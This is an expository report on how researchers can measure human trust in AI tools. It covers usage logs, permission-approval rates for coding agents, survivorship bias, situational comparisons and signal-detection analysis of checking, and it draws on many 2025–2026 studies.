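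Pressure to use AI at work is common. In SHRM's *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), 45 percent of entry-level and early-career workers reported it. Some employers require a set amount of time on AI platforms or a set number of tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies measure use, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026). Employers also withdraw these incentives, and The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) attributes one such change to cost. Use could fall after a change like that even if trust in the tools had risen.

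### Habit and lack of alternatives

People can also come to use AI more without deciding to. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) examines how people bring subjective personal questions to large language models. It defines oracle use as asking the model for a judgement or decision, such as "What should my fitness goals be?" Asking for some ways to identify fitness goals is not oracle use, because the person still makes the choice.

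Fifty-two regular users of ChatGPT or Claude donated their chat histories, about 140,000 messages from December 2022 to August 2026, and another language model sorted the messages. The share of oracle requests rose steadily across three-month periods. The correlation between time and share was 0.80, which measures how consistent the rise was but not its size.

Before seeing the analysis, participants ranked eight roles by how often they used AI in each. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role, compared with the six or seven expected from random guessing. As a group, they ranked having the AI make decisions fourth, although it was the most common role in their histories. They ranked asking it to lay out different perspectives second, although it was the second least common. About two thirds expressed surprise at their results, and 23 said they used AI more than they would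 like.

Those 23 people are the clearest evidence of habit here because they used AI more than they wanted to. One participant described typing "what comes to my head" without thinking first. The surprise is harder to interpret. People may stop noticing how often they consult a system because they have come to trust it, just as they stop noticing how often they look at a clock. Some may also have been surprised by the categories rather than by their own behaviour, and the group was small and consisted entirely of people who already used AI for personal matters. Still, if people don't know that their use is growing, the growth can't reflect a series of deliberate decisions to trust the system.

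Circumstances also affected this use. One participant reported asking AI to make decisions when stressed or facing big choices, and working things out alone when life returned to normal. This participant's monthly usage would rise in a bad month, which might look like growing attachment to the system.

There is less evidence on people who return because they have no alternative. One participant in the study called their use "kind of unavoidable" because of their work, and the designer in Ma's experiment felt uncomfortable asking AI but needed to. These are only two people, but the analyst could end up in the same position. If her company closes its old reporting tool and the assistant becomes the only way to produce a chart, she will return every week whether she trusts it or not.

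### Approvals and defaults

An approval seems to be stronger evidence of trust than repeated use, because the user has seen a specific action and agreed to it. Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Anthropic sells the product and published the figures to argue for removing most of the prompts, so it has an interest in showing that people review commands badly.

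If 97 percent of commands are harmless, a person who reads every one carefully will approve 97 percent of them, so that approval rate alone doesn't show that users trust the agent. The lower approval rate for plans also doesn't mean that users trust the agent less when it plans. A user may reject a sensible plan because they want the work done differently, while a command that lists the files in a folder leaves little to disagree about.

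Anthropic had a research vendor test whether 1,053 paid professional testers looked at what they approved. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The rest would have approved the prompt whether it was harmless or dangerous, so their approvals contained almost no information about the command.

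Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Learned trust could explain the drop. Under the Beta-Bernoulli rule, a tester who began with a belief of 0.70 and a strength of 10 would reach 0.95 after fifty harmless commands. Boredom and tiredness, which are situational, could explain it equally well. All three increase over a session, so we can't tell from the drop alone whether learned trust or the situation caused it. Testers who click without reading may also get through more prompts, which would make them more common among those who reached fifty.

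The testers worked in a special environment and not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. The exact rates may therefore not apply to everyday work, but the test does show that many approvals can come from people who have stopped reading.

Users can also stop the prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users had at some point turned the permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. One click on "don't ask again" can replace hundreds of later approvals, and the agent then asks only about commands the user has not exempted. The approval rate therefore leaves out many of the decisions in which users gave the agent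 the most freedom.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had already chosen another setting. In this mode, an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most of its other Claude apps the following week.

Any trend in approvals that crosses one of these dates compares different sets of prompts. Suppose that before the change users see 1,000 prompts. They approve 99 percent of the 900 that concern routine commands and 79 percent of the 100 that concern riskier ones, for an overall rate of 97 percent. If the automated check then handles all the routine commands and only the riskier ones still reach users, the approval rate drops to 79 percent and the share of actions that run without a person's approval jumps, although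 users' trust has not changed.

The change also makes the use of auto mode weaker evidence of trust. Before August, people who ran Claude Code in auto mode had usually chosen it, which was some evidence that they trusted the agent or the automated check. Since then, they may simply never have opened the menu. Switching back to manual approval now takes effort, so it has become the more informative choice.

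### Cheap checking and better products

A user who can check an output quickly has a good reason to keep using a system that is often wrong. Suppose the analyst needs 30 minutes to write a chart script herself and 5 minutes to check one from the assistant. If the assistant's script is wrong, she throws it away and writes her own, having lost 5 minutes. If it is right, she saves 25. Asking the assistant is therefore worthwhile on average if

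p > 5 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.17

where p is again her estimate of the chance that the script is right. She could return every day to an assistant that she expects to fail four times out of five. The calculation assumes that asking takes no time and that a check finds every error. With the earlier figures for charts, she needed p above 0.75 before she would run a script unread. Anywhere between 0.17 and 0.75, she uses the assistant and checks everything.

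People can use AI heavily without trusting it much if its output is easy to check. This may be true of the 48 percent of developers in the 2026 survey who trust AI output when they can easily verify it. But people who could check don't always do so. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that 66 percent of employees have used AI output in their work without evaluating it, though this figure doesn't separate people who did so once from those who do so daily.

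Changes to the product also affect use. If the assistant becomes more accurate and the analyst notices, her learned trust rises and she may use it more. But she may also use it more because it has become faster or cheaper, or because a new button puts it inside her spreadsheet, and none of these changes makes its scripts more likely to be right. A change in how a model answers can also alter what people ask of it. *LLMs as Oracles* reports that, in data from 1,015 people, models biased towards a particular perspective led to more oracle use.

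A steady count of uses can also hide such changes. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed 95 developers who answered two questionnaires. How often they used AI coding assistants did not change significantly, but 82 percent had changed their combination of tools, and the average number of tools per person had risen from 1.9 to 2.9. Much of what these developers had learned about their old tools may not have applied to the new ones. A record that combined all the tools as "AI use" would show a stable habit even though people were starting again with different tools.

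In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 61 percent of developers reported relying on AI tools more than when they first adopted them, and 14.5 percent reported relying on them less. This could reflect good experiences, better tools or both. It could also be a selection effect, since developers who had stopped using the tools may have been less likely to be surveyed.

### When disappointed users leave

Users who lose trust in a system may stop using it and so disappear from a log of current users. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 187 users of language models how hallucinations (plausible but false statements by the model) had affected their trust. Almost half reported no change, 20 percent a minor loss and 31 percent a significant loss. One person who had relied on ChatGPT for summaries wrote, "Let's see if I'll stop using ChatGPT altogether."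 Another five people in the survey, who would not appear in any usage log, did not use language models at all, and mistrust was among their reasons.

Trust can seem to grow with experience even when nobody's trust has changed, if users who distrust a system leave faster than those who trust it. Suppose 1,000 people sign up for an assistant, 500 who trust it and 500 who don't. Each month, 5 percent of the remaining trusting users and 20 percent of the remaining distrusting users leave. After six months, about 368 trusting and 131 distrusting users remain, so the share who trust the assistant has risen from 50 to 74 percent. A survey comparing new users with six-month users would find much higher trust in the second group, and a reader could mistake this for an effect of experience. That mistake is an example of survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions about a whole group from the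 members who remain.

The same problem arises in Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else, using conversations from one week in February. The longer-standing users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, as judged by Claude itself.

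Part of the gap may exist because these users brought easier or more suitable tasks. It shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people only within the same narrowly defined tasks, and was about 4 points when Anthropic also accounted for the model, the kind of use and the country. Anthropic suggests that people may learn to use Claude better through practice. It also notes that early adopters may have been more technical from the start, and that people who got poor results may have left. Anthropic did not observe those who signed up a year ago and no longer use Claude.

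The statistical controls make the two groups' tasks more alike, but they don't correct for the people missing from one group. If users who are bad at writing requests tend to leave in their first few months, longer-standing users will do better within each task and country, even if no individual improves. Distinguishing this effect from learning requires following the same people over time, including those who leave.

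Another weakness of tenure is that it starts at sign-up, so a person who opened an account a year ago, forgot about it and came back last week counts as experienced. The study also measures success, not trust. Frequent success should raise learned trust if users notice it, but the longer-standing users were less inclined to hand over whole tasks and more likely to work through them with Claude step by step. They might seem less trusting than newcomers if judged only by how much they delegated.

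### When use does carry information

People who use AI more do tend to trust it more. In Bouyzourn and Birch's survey of students, trust in ChatGPT averaged 3.43 out of 5 among those who used it more than once a week, compared with 2.85 among the rest. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.58 between an index of use and an index of trust among software developers. That correlation is substantial, but it leaves about two thirds of the variation in trust unexplained.

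Both findings come from a single point in time, so trust may have led to use, or use may have led to trust. The developers' trust index also measures other attitudes. Only one of its four statements mentions trust directly, and another is about whether AI tools make the respondent more productive. Among the developers who regularly used coding agents, 36 percent agreed that they trust their AI tools more than themselves for many tasks, and 47 percent disagreed.

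Survey data allow the same calculation with real figures for a related attitude, whether people view AI favourably. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 62 percent of all respondents did, compared with 71 percent of daily users. Learning that a respondent uses AI every day should therefore raise the estimated chance of a favourable view from 62 to 71 percent, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. This is somewhat stronger evidence than the ratio of 1.2 in the invented company, but still weak.

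The ratio is much larger when distrusting people have little reason to return. In the invented company, 20 trusting and 5 distrusting users returned by choice in any one week. If a person was free to stay away, one return raises the probability that they trust the assistant from 50 to 80 percent. A second return raises it to 94 percent if free users make a fresh decision each week. Recording who has to use the assistant would make the log far more informative than adding another nine weeks of counts.

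Use is also stronger evidence of trust when it takes money or effort, when good alternatives are available, and when errors are hard to catch. Suppose the analyst's company provides one assistant for free, but she pays for another herself and runs the billing scripts it writes without reading them. Few people who distrusted the second assistant would do that. In the experiment by Anthis's team, people bid less for an AI tool when they had seen more errors, which shows that use can be better evidence of trust when people have to pay.

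Ordinary logs contain some situations in which the user had a choice. An employee who sends 350 queries when the target is 200 has chosen to send the last 150, and those are better evidence of the employee's opinion of the assistant than the first 200. Continued use after the employer drops the target is also better evidence. Choices against a default are informative too, though not always about trust. In the Economic Index, paying users chose Opus, Claude's most capable class of models at the time, for 55 percent of computing tasks but only 45 percent of educational ones, although the default was the less expensive Sonnet. These users may have been saving their limited allowance of Opus for harder work while trusting Sonnet with the rest.

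Even when someone uses an assistant voluntarily and pays for it, the trust behind that use could be learned or situational. The analyst may pay for her second assistant because it has served her well for months, or because the billing run falls at the end of the month, when she has no time to write the scripts herself and is more willing to accept help. If the deadline is the reason, she should use the assistant less in the first week of the next month, even though her experience with it hasn't changed.

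## Measuring situational trust by comparing situations

A researcher can see how the situation affects a user's behaviour by comparing calm days with rushed ones, or charts with bills. If the analyst reads most of her coding assistant's scripts on Tuesday but few on Wednesday, when a report is due, the deadline is a more likely cause of the change than anything she learned about the assistant overnight.

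### The basic comparison

The design compares the same user in two situations, within a period too short for much learning. The situations can differ in stakes, workload, time pressure or subject. The measure is

situational shift = checking rate in situation B − checking rate in situation A

Suppose that in one week the analyst checks 5 of 20 chart scripts and 13 of 20 billing scripts. Her checking rate is 25 percent for chart scripts and 65 percent for billing scripts, a shift of 40 percentage points. If the situation is a quantity, such as the hours left before a deadline, the researcher divides the shift by the change in that quantity. For example, if an analyst checks 60 percent of scripts with eight hours left and 36 percent with two hours left, her checking rate falls by an average of 4 percentage points per hour. The shift alone measures situational reliance, not situational trust.

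The comparison is between situations for the same person, because people differ greatly in how much they check. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants answered six questions with a chatbot's help and could also consult other sources. The two most common patterns were consulting them for all six questions (82 people) and for none (63 people).

Such differences can create an apparent shift where none exists. Suppose a cautious employee checks 80 percent of scripts and a relaxed colleague checks 20 percent, whatever the scripts are for. The cautious employee handles 90 scripts for bills and 10 for charts, and the relaxed one handles 10 for bills and 90 for charts. Their combined log shows a checking rate of 74 percent for bills and 26 percent for charts, although neither of them treats the two differently. Subtracting each employee's rate for charts from their own rate for bills gives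 the correct shift, zero. More generally, if a user's checking rate is h in situation A and h + b in situation B, subtracting the first from the second leaves b, whatever h is.

Someone who already checks everything can't check more when the stakes rise, so seeing no change in that person's checking is weak evidence about their trust. Researchers should report how many users had room to check either more or less.

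How short the period has to be depends on the user. The analyst's belief of 0.90 has a strength of 200, so under the Beta-Bernoulli rule ten more good scripts raise it to only 0.905. A newcomer's belief of 0.90 with a strength of 10 would rise to 0.95 after the same ten scripts. A week may therefore be short enough for the analyst but too long for the newcomer. Walker and colleagues argue that experience depends on the number of distinct situations a person has encountered, not on time or distance, so a user can learn a lot from an hour on an unfamiliar kind of task. It is safer to compare situations that the user already knows, and to alternate between them so that any learning affects both.

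### Coding situations from a log

Logs rarely show how much was at stake or how rushed the user was. Researchers have to infer this from other records, and each inference can be wrong.

| Feature | Evidence in the log | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | File type or folder | The billing file is a test copy |
| Reversibility | Whether the action sends, deletes or only drafts | A backup makes the deletion reversible |
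| Time pressure | Time left before a deadline in a calendar | A manager moved the deadline by phone |
| Tiredness | Hour of the day, time since the first session | The user started work long before opening the tool |
| Workload | Number of tasks running in parallel | Some are idle, and meetings don't appear |

Random labelling errors make the shift look smaller. Suppose the analyst checks 25 percent of scripts for charts and 65 percent of scripts for bills, with equal numbers of each, and a program labels a fifth of each kind as the other. The measured checking rate is then 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 65 = 33 percent for charts and 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 65 = 57 percent for bills, so the measured shift is 24 points instead of 40.

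Rare situations are harder still, because even a low error rate can fill a small category with false cases. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified nearly a million actions by agents built on the company's models, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. If that share is right, 80 of every 10,000 actions are irreversible. A classifier that finds all 80 but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest adds about 99 false cases, so more than half of the actions it labels irreversible are reversible. Researchers therefore need to check a sample of each category by hand. When Anthropic did this for its labels of human involvement, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic also could not tell whether some actions, such as financial trades, were real or simulated.

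The most misleading errors occur when a situation's label depends on the behaviour it should explain. A language model that reads a whole session may call a script high-stakes because the user checked it carefully. To prevent this, the researcher can show the model only what existed before the user acted. Instructions for coding behaviour also shouldn't assume its cause. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) has a language model describe how users verify an agent's work, and its instructions equate the low end with "implicit trust, no checking", so a coder who follows them assumes that users who don't check trust the agent.

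The definition of a check must also stay the same across situations. Of the roughly 500 researchers in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 53 percent ran the code, 19 percent read it and 2 percent had someone else look at the work. If the analyst runs chart scripts on test data but asks a colleague to read the bills, the log will show more checking for charts. Time pressure can also change the size of an output. In *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), a study of programming contests with tight deadlines, participants who preferred small, reviewable pieces of code accepted larger ones under pressure. One unchecked output may then contain as much code as ten did before, so researchers should also calculate the share of lines that users checked.

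Public collections of logs vary in how well they suit this work. *AgentLogs* (2026) points out that one existing dataset removes prompts and agent output before release, which leaves researchers little to use when coding the subject or the stakes. Another dataset, *SWE-chat* (2026), keeps full logs, but developers must install a logging tool and save its records with their code, which favours successful sessions. If developers save fewer records of rushed work that failed, the data will understate the effect of a deadline.

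### When users choose the tasks

Users decide which tasks to give the AI, and the decision may depend on the situation. The 22 developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025) used AI in 120 of 445 documented work tasks. Suppose the analyst writes difficult bills herself when she is busy and hands over only the simple ones. Her checking rate for bills will fall on busy days even if she checks each kind of bill as often as before.

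Anthropic found a pattern that could have a similar cause. Humans were involved in some way in 87 percent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67 percent on highly complex ones. People may supervise complex tasks less because they have so many steps, but the company also suggests that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who grant agents more independence. Since it could not follow individual users in this part of its data, it could not compare each person's simple and complex tasks.

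Randomising one feature of the situation solves the problem if it happens after the user has handed over the task. For example, the analyst's employer could flip a coin to decide whether a finished billing script goes to a second reviewer, and tell her the result before she decides whether to read the script. The two groups of scripts would then be equally difficult on average. The employer can do this without deceiving her or exposing customers to extra risk, as long as it reviews the other scripts later.

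Outside shocks are a weaker substitute. If a colleague falls ill and the analyst's workload doubles overnight, she has no reason to change her opinion of the assistant. But she may start giving it different work, so the researcher should compare the tasks before and after, or look only at scripts she had requested before she heard the news. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) aimed to separate two explanations of why clinicians override alerts in hospital software. They may be overloaded by the amount and complexity of their work, which is a situational cause, or desensitised by seeing the same alert repeatedly. Busy clinicians may see more alerts of every kind, so a study has to measure both their workload and how often they see each alert.

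Assigning tasks to people also removes their choice, but the tasks still differ in several features at once. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students complete the same five everyday tasks with one AI agent and rate it from 1 to 5 after each task. Average trust was 3.10 for drafting and sending an email to a professor, and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other four tasks. Students' desire for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and at most 2.85 for the other tasks. Checking whether an assignment was ready to submit had the highest stakes, but its ratings were similar to those of the low-stakes tasks.

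Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone are not enough. They acknowledge that the email task differed from the others in several ways. One was the agent's perceived success, which students rated at 3.70 for the email and at least 4.30 for every other task. Students also gave their ratings after the agent had sent the email without showing it to them, which taught them something about the agent as well as the task. Part of the drop in trust may therefore be a drop in learned trust. Students' stated need to check the result did not differ significantly between tasks, so a log of checks might not have shown the drop at all.

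Pochampally and colleagues recommend separating the features by varying reversibility and visibility independently while keeping the stakes the same. With two versions of each feature, this takes four kinds of task: reversible and private, reversible and public, irreversible and private, and irreversible and public.

### When the AI is less accurate on hard tasks

If an assistant gets 95 percent of charts right but only 70 percent of bills, its users have a good reason to check bills more, even when the stakes and deadlines are the same. People respond to such differences in accuracy, sometimes without a change in trust. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), people used an automated aid to identify colours. Its reliability rose from 50 to 100 percent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 percent for the other.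 People depended on the aid more when it was more reliable, but the two groups' reported trust did not differ.

In an experiment, the researcher can set the AI's accuracy. Each participant in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) saw eight answers, one for each combination of right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without sources. The researchers could therefore compare how the same person responded to different kinds of answer at equal accuracy.

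With everyday logs, someone has to measure accuracy afterwards by auditing a random sample of outputs. The sample must include outputs the user never read, because otherwise the audit will find errors only in scripts that already looked suspicious. If the audit finds similar error rates for bills before a deadline and bills at other times, the researcher can compare the two groups. Comparing a bill with an equally reliable chart is less convincing, since the analyst may not know that they are equally reliable.

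### Asking for a probability

Under the checking rule, a situational shift can come from a change in p (the user's estimate of the chance that the output is right), L (the loss if an error passes) or k (the cost of checking). To separate a change in p from a change in L or k, the tool can occasionally display the question "How likely is it that this script is right?" just before the user decides what to do, with an answer from 0 to 100 percent.

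The researcher can compare the analyst's average answers for charts and bills, and can also look at only the scripts the analyst rated between 80 and 90 percent. If the analyst checks 20 percent of these scripts for charts and 60 percent of those for bills, her belief in the scripts can't explain much of the 40-point gap. The gap must come mostly from the stakes, the effort of checking or a company rule.

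Researchers have asked similar questions for some time. In *How Can I Trust You?*, a driving-simulator study, participants rated their trust in the system "at the moment" from 1 to 7 eight times per drive. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) asked people whether they trusted an AI agent's plan and counted a "yes" as correct only if the plan had the top quality score. A yes-or-no answer is quick to give and easy to score, but a user whose estimate falls from 95 to 75 percent may answer "yes" both times. If users give a probability instead, the researcher can see the change and compare their estimates with how often the outputs were right.

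*An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* notes that waiting until the end of a task to ask for a rating is less reliable, because memory and the outcome can colour the answer. But Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams*, warn that repeated surveys tire people and lead them to anchor on their earlier answers. Asking every time may also remind the user to check. Asking at a random tenth of outputs reduces these effects. It also makes it possible to measure the reminder's effect, since any difference in checking between outputs with and without the question must come from the question or from chance.

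When questions are rare, each person provides few answers. Suppose the analyst's true averages are 85 percent for charts and 75 percent for bills, and her individual answers vary around them with a standard deviation of 15 points. Detecting the difference with 80 percent probability at the usual 5 percent significance level takes about 35 answers in each situation. At forty scripts a week and one question for every ten scripts, she would need more than four months to provide them, and by then she would have learned a good deal about the assistant. Eighteen colleagues could provide the same number of answers in a week, with each person's answers compared only with their own. The result would be an average for the group rather than a measure of any one employee.

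### Sensible and arbitrary checking

A user can check or accept the right share of an AI's answers but choose the wrong ones. The AI answers in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) were correct 70 percent of the time, so a user with the right level of reliance should accept about 70 percent of them. But someone who accepted 70 of 100 answers at random would accept 21 wrong ones and reject 21 right ones. The study therefore looked separately at how people handled the incorrect answers.

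Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out signals from noise, separates the amount of checking from its aim. A hit is a check on a wrong output, and a false alarm is a check on a right one. H is the share of wrong outputs that the user checks, and F is the share of right outputs that the user checks. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity is zero if checks fall equally often on right and wrong outputs. A negative bias means that the user tends to check, and a positive one that the user tends not to.

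Suppose the analyst and a colleague each receive 100 charts and 100 bills, and 20 of each are wrong. The two people treat the charts the same way as each other but differ in how they treat the bills.

| Scripts | Hits | False alarms | Checking rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts, either person | 12 of 20 | 17 of 80 | 29% | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Bills, the analyst | 19 of 20 | 55 of 80 | 74% | 1.0 | −1.0 |
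| Bills, the colleague | 15 of 20 | 59 of 80 | 74% | 0.0 | −0.6 |

The calculation adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, a common correction that *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) also applies. Without it, a user who checked every wrong output would have an infinite d′.

The analyst and the colleague both have a situational shift of 45 points. The analyst checks bills more readily than charts but is equally good at picking out the wrong ones in both. The colleague's checks catch no more wrong bills than random checks would. If each check takes 5 minutes and each missed error wastes 60, the analyst spends 74 × 5 + 1 × 60 = 430 minutes on bills. The colleague spends 74 × 5 + 5 × 60 = 670 minutes, more than the 500 minutes it would take to check every bill.

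A sensible user's bias should change with the stakes. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out the general principle that the best threshold for responding depends on the payoffs. With the costs in the rule for checking, the best bias is

best c = ln[(share right ÷ share wrong) × k ÷ (L − k)] ÷ d′

For a d′ of 1, the formula gives 0.29 for charts, where a missed error wastes 20 minutes, and −1.01 for bills. The analyst's values are close to both. The formula doesn't work when d′ is zero, which means the person can't tell right scripts from wrong ones. That person should check either all or none of the scripts of each kind, which here means all the scripts for bills and none for charts.

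A careful person can still have a low d′, because a wrong bill may look exactly like a right one until someone checks it. Some interfaces seem to help people decide when to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested ways of showing people how uncertain a language model was. With one version, people looked for outside evidence less often when the model was right than when it was wrong. Researchers can also fix the number of checks and observe only which items people choose to check. In *U-Lens* (2026), people had a limited number of checks to use on whichever statements in an AI's answer they thought most important to verify.

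The same method applies to accepting advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets. It counted following correct advice as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm. When the AI disagreed with people's first answers, they adopted its advice 34 percent of the time if it was right and 20 percent if it was wrong. These averages imply a d′ of only about 0.4 and a bias of 0.6 against changing their answers. Encouraging these people to trust AI more would change the bias, but they would still be poor at telling good advice from bad.

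### The same people across six coding tasks

People can check a wrong output and still miss the error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this by recording 36 people step by step as they completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible defect, which made the supplied tests fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect, which the tests did not catch. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. The order of conditions varied between people, and everyone saw their results after the first three tasks. The study varied the defects but not the stakes, so it measures how people oversee an agent rather than situational trust itself.

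Participants did something beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 usable silent-defect tasks, a checking rate of 92 percent. But they examined risks specific to the task in only 40, and produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects by reading and editing the code directly, for a total of 28, or 39 percent of the 71 tasks. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

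After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions. A person's ratings were higher on tasks where they had spent more time than usual (r = 0.26) or run the code more often than usual (r = 0.16). Neither relationship was significant between people, so someone who consistently gave high ratings had not necessarily checked more than someone who gave low ones. This directly supports comparing people with themselves. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves on average 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught (p = .014). However, because they gave the ratings afterward, finding a defect may itself have convinced them that they had been thorough.

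Confidence was much less informative. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants left a silent defect in place, they rated their confidence that the solution met all requirements at 4 or 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks they solved and 5.8 on those they didn't, but part of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code.

Experience affected the results even within one session. Participants fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after they had seen their results. The previous task may also have mattered. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between (p = .046). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people more alert and that a single success made that alertness fade. But people who had not yet seen a visible failure in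 that round fixed about 39 percent, far more than 1 in 11, so fading alertness can't be the whole explanation. The 1 in 11 figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty, with success rates from 8 to 75 percent.

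## Measuring learned trust by comparing experience

A researcher can measure the effect of experience by comparing people in the same situation who have had different experiences with the AI. Suppose the analyst finds an error in a chart script on Monday and reads more of her chart scripts for the rest of the week. If colleagues who do similar work and found no such error don't start reading more of theirs, the error is the most likely cause.

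Researchers can look at how much checking changes after an error, how long the change lasts, whether it persists after a break from the tool, and whether it carries over to another task or a new model version. These results can help distinguish learned trust from situational trust and from habit, meaning repeating a usual action without weighing the evidence.

In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) found in public chat logs that users' phrasing settled within three to five sessions. Their fitted curves imply that after twenty sessions, a long-term user has made about 14 kinds of request on average but phrased them in only three or four ways. Users may settle into a checking routine just as fast, though checking is a different behavior from phrasing.

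### Checking after an error

The basic measure compares users who discovered an error with similar users who did not:

error effect = change in checking rate (users who found an error) − change in checking rate (matched users)

Suppose both groups checked 30 percent of their chart scripts in the month before. In the two weeks afterwards, the rate rises to 48 percent among users who found an error and to 33 percent among the matched users. The effect of finding an error is 18 − 3 = 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 3 points removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a quiet fortnight.

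Matching users is difficult because people who check more also find more errors. A good comparison is between two users who each checked a chart script in the same week, where one user's script was wrong and the other's was right. Both users checked, so they differ mainly in what they found. Their requests should be equally difficult, because a user with harder requests will encounter more errors and may have more reason to check regardless of past errors.

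An error can also change the analyst's circumstances. She has to repair the chart, which leaves her less time, and her manager may start watching her work. Researchers should therefore exclude the day of the repair and check whether anyone introduced a new rule.

The matched users may also hear about the error. *Algorithm Aversion*, a field study of ridesharing drivers, names herding and experience of the context as two important reasons drivers avoided an algorithm's advice on where to go. If users of a coding assistant follow each other in the same way, the analyst's closest colleagues are a poor comparison group. Users from another team would be better, provided they have similar experience with both the work and the tool.

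The size of the effect may differ between the laboratory and everyday life. In a 2015 experiment, people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err faster than they lost confidence in themselves after their own errors. Lin tested this with 221,000 real insulin-dosing decisions in *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* and found the opposite. The patients may have had much more experience with their algorithm than laboratory participants usually have, and one more error should change a firm belief less.

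An average effect of 15 points could mean that everyone checks slightly more or that a few people start checking everything. Researchers can distinguish these cases by analysing whether a user's checking changes and, separately, how much it changes, as Biswas and colleagues did with belief ratings.

A change in the right direction can still leave a user checking too much or too little. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested this with language models instead of people. They wrote 36 pairs of histories in which the model's past actions were the same but the evidence about its partner, or the process that produced that evidence, differed. The best next action differed in 31 pairs. It was the same in the other five, so the test could also detect models that changed their action without good reason.

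Three of the seven models correctly switched or kept their action in every pair, but they did not always choose the best action. In one scenario, the best choice was a basic contract after the partner succeeded and a stricter one after it failed. Two models chose the stricter contract after success and an even stricter one after failure. Similarly, a person whose checking rises from 60 to 80 percent after an error may have learned from it and still be checking far more than necessary.

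Researchers could use a similar design with people by showing two randomly chosen groups the same recorded session, with a single result differing between the groups. Public logs could also provide data. *SWE-chat* contains almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user prompts, though a study would need developers with enough sessions both before and after an error.

### How long the change lasts

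The updating rule for learned trust predicts how the effect of an error should fade. Take two users with the same starting belief, held with strength S, who have each seen n outputs. Their records are identical except that one output failed for one user and succeeded for the other. Their beliefs differ by

1 ÷ (S + n)

With S = 10, the difference is 9 percentage points if users have seen only that output, 5 points after ten outputs and 2.5 points after thirty. The error's effect on learned trust therefore shrinks as users see more outputs, however long that takes. Alarm or embarrassment should fade with time rather than with the number of outputs.

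Researchers can tell learned trust from alarm by comparing users who gain experience at different rates. Suppose one user receives 40 scripts a week and another receives 5, and both find an error after similar amounts of experience. If learned trust explains their extra checking, the checking should fade after a similar number of scripts, which the heavy user will reach in far fewer days. If alarm explains it, the checking should fade after a similar number of days for both. Extra checking that continues after hundreds of good scripts probably has another cause, such as a new rule or habit.

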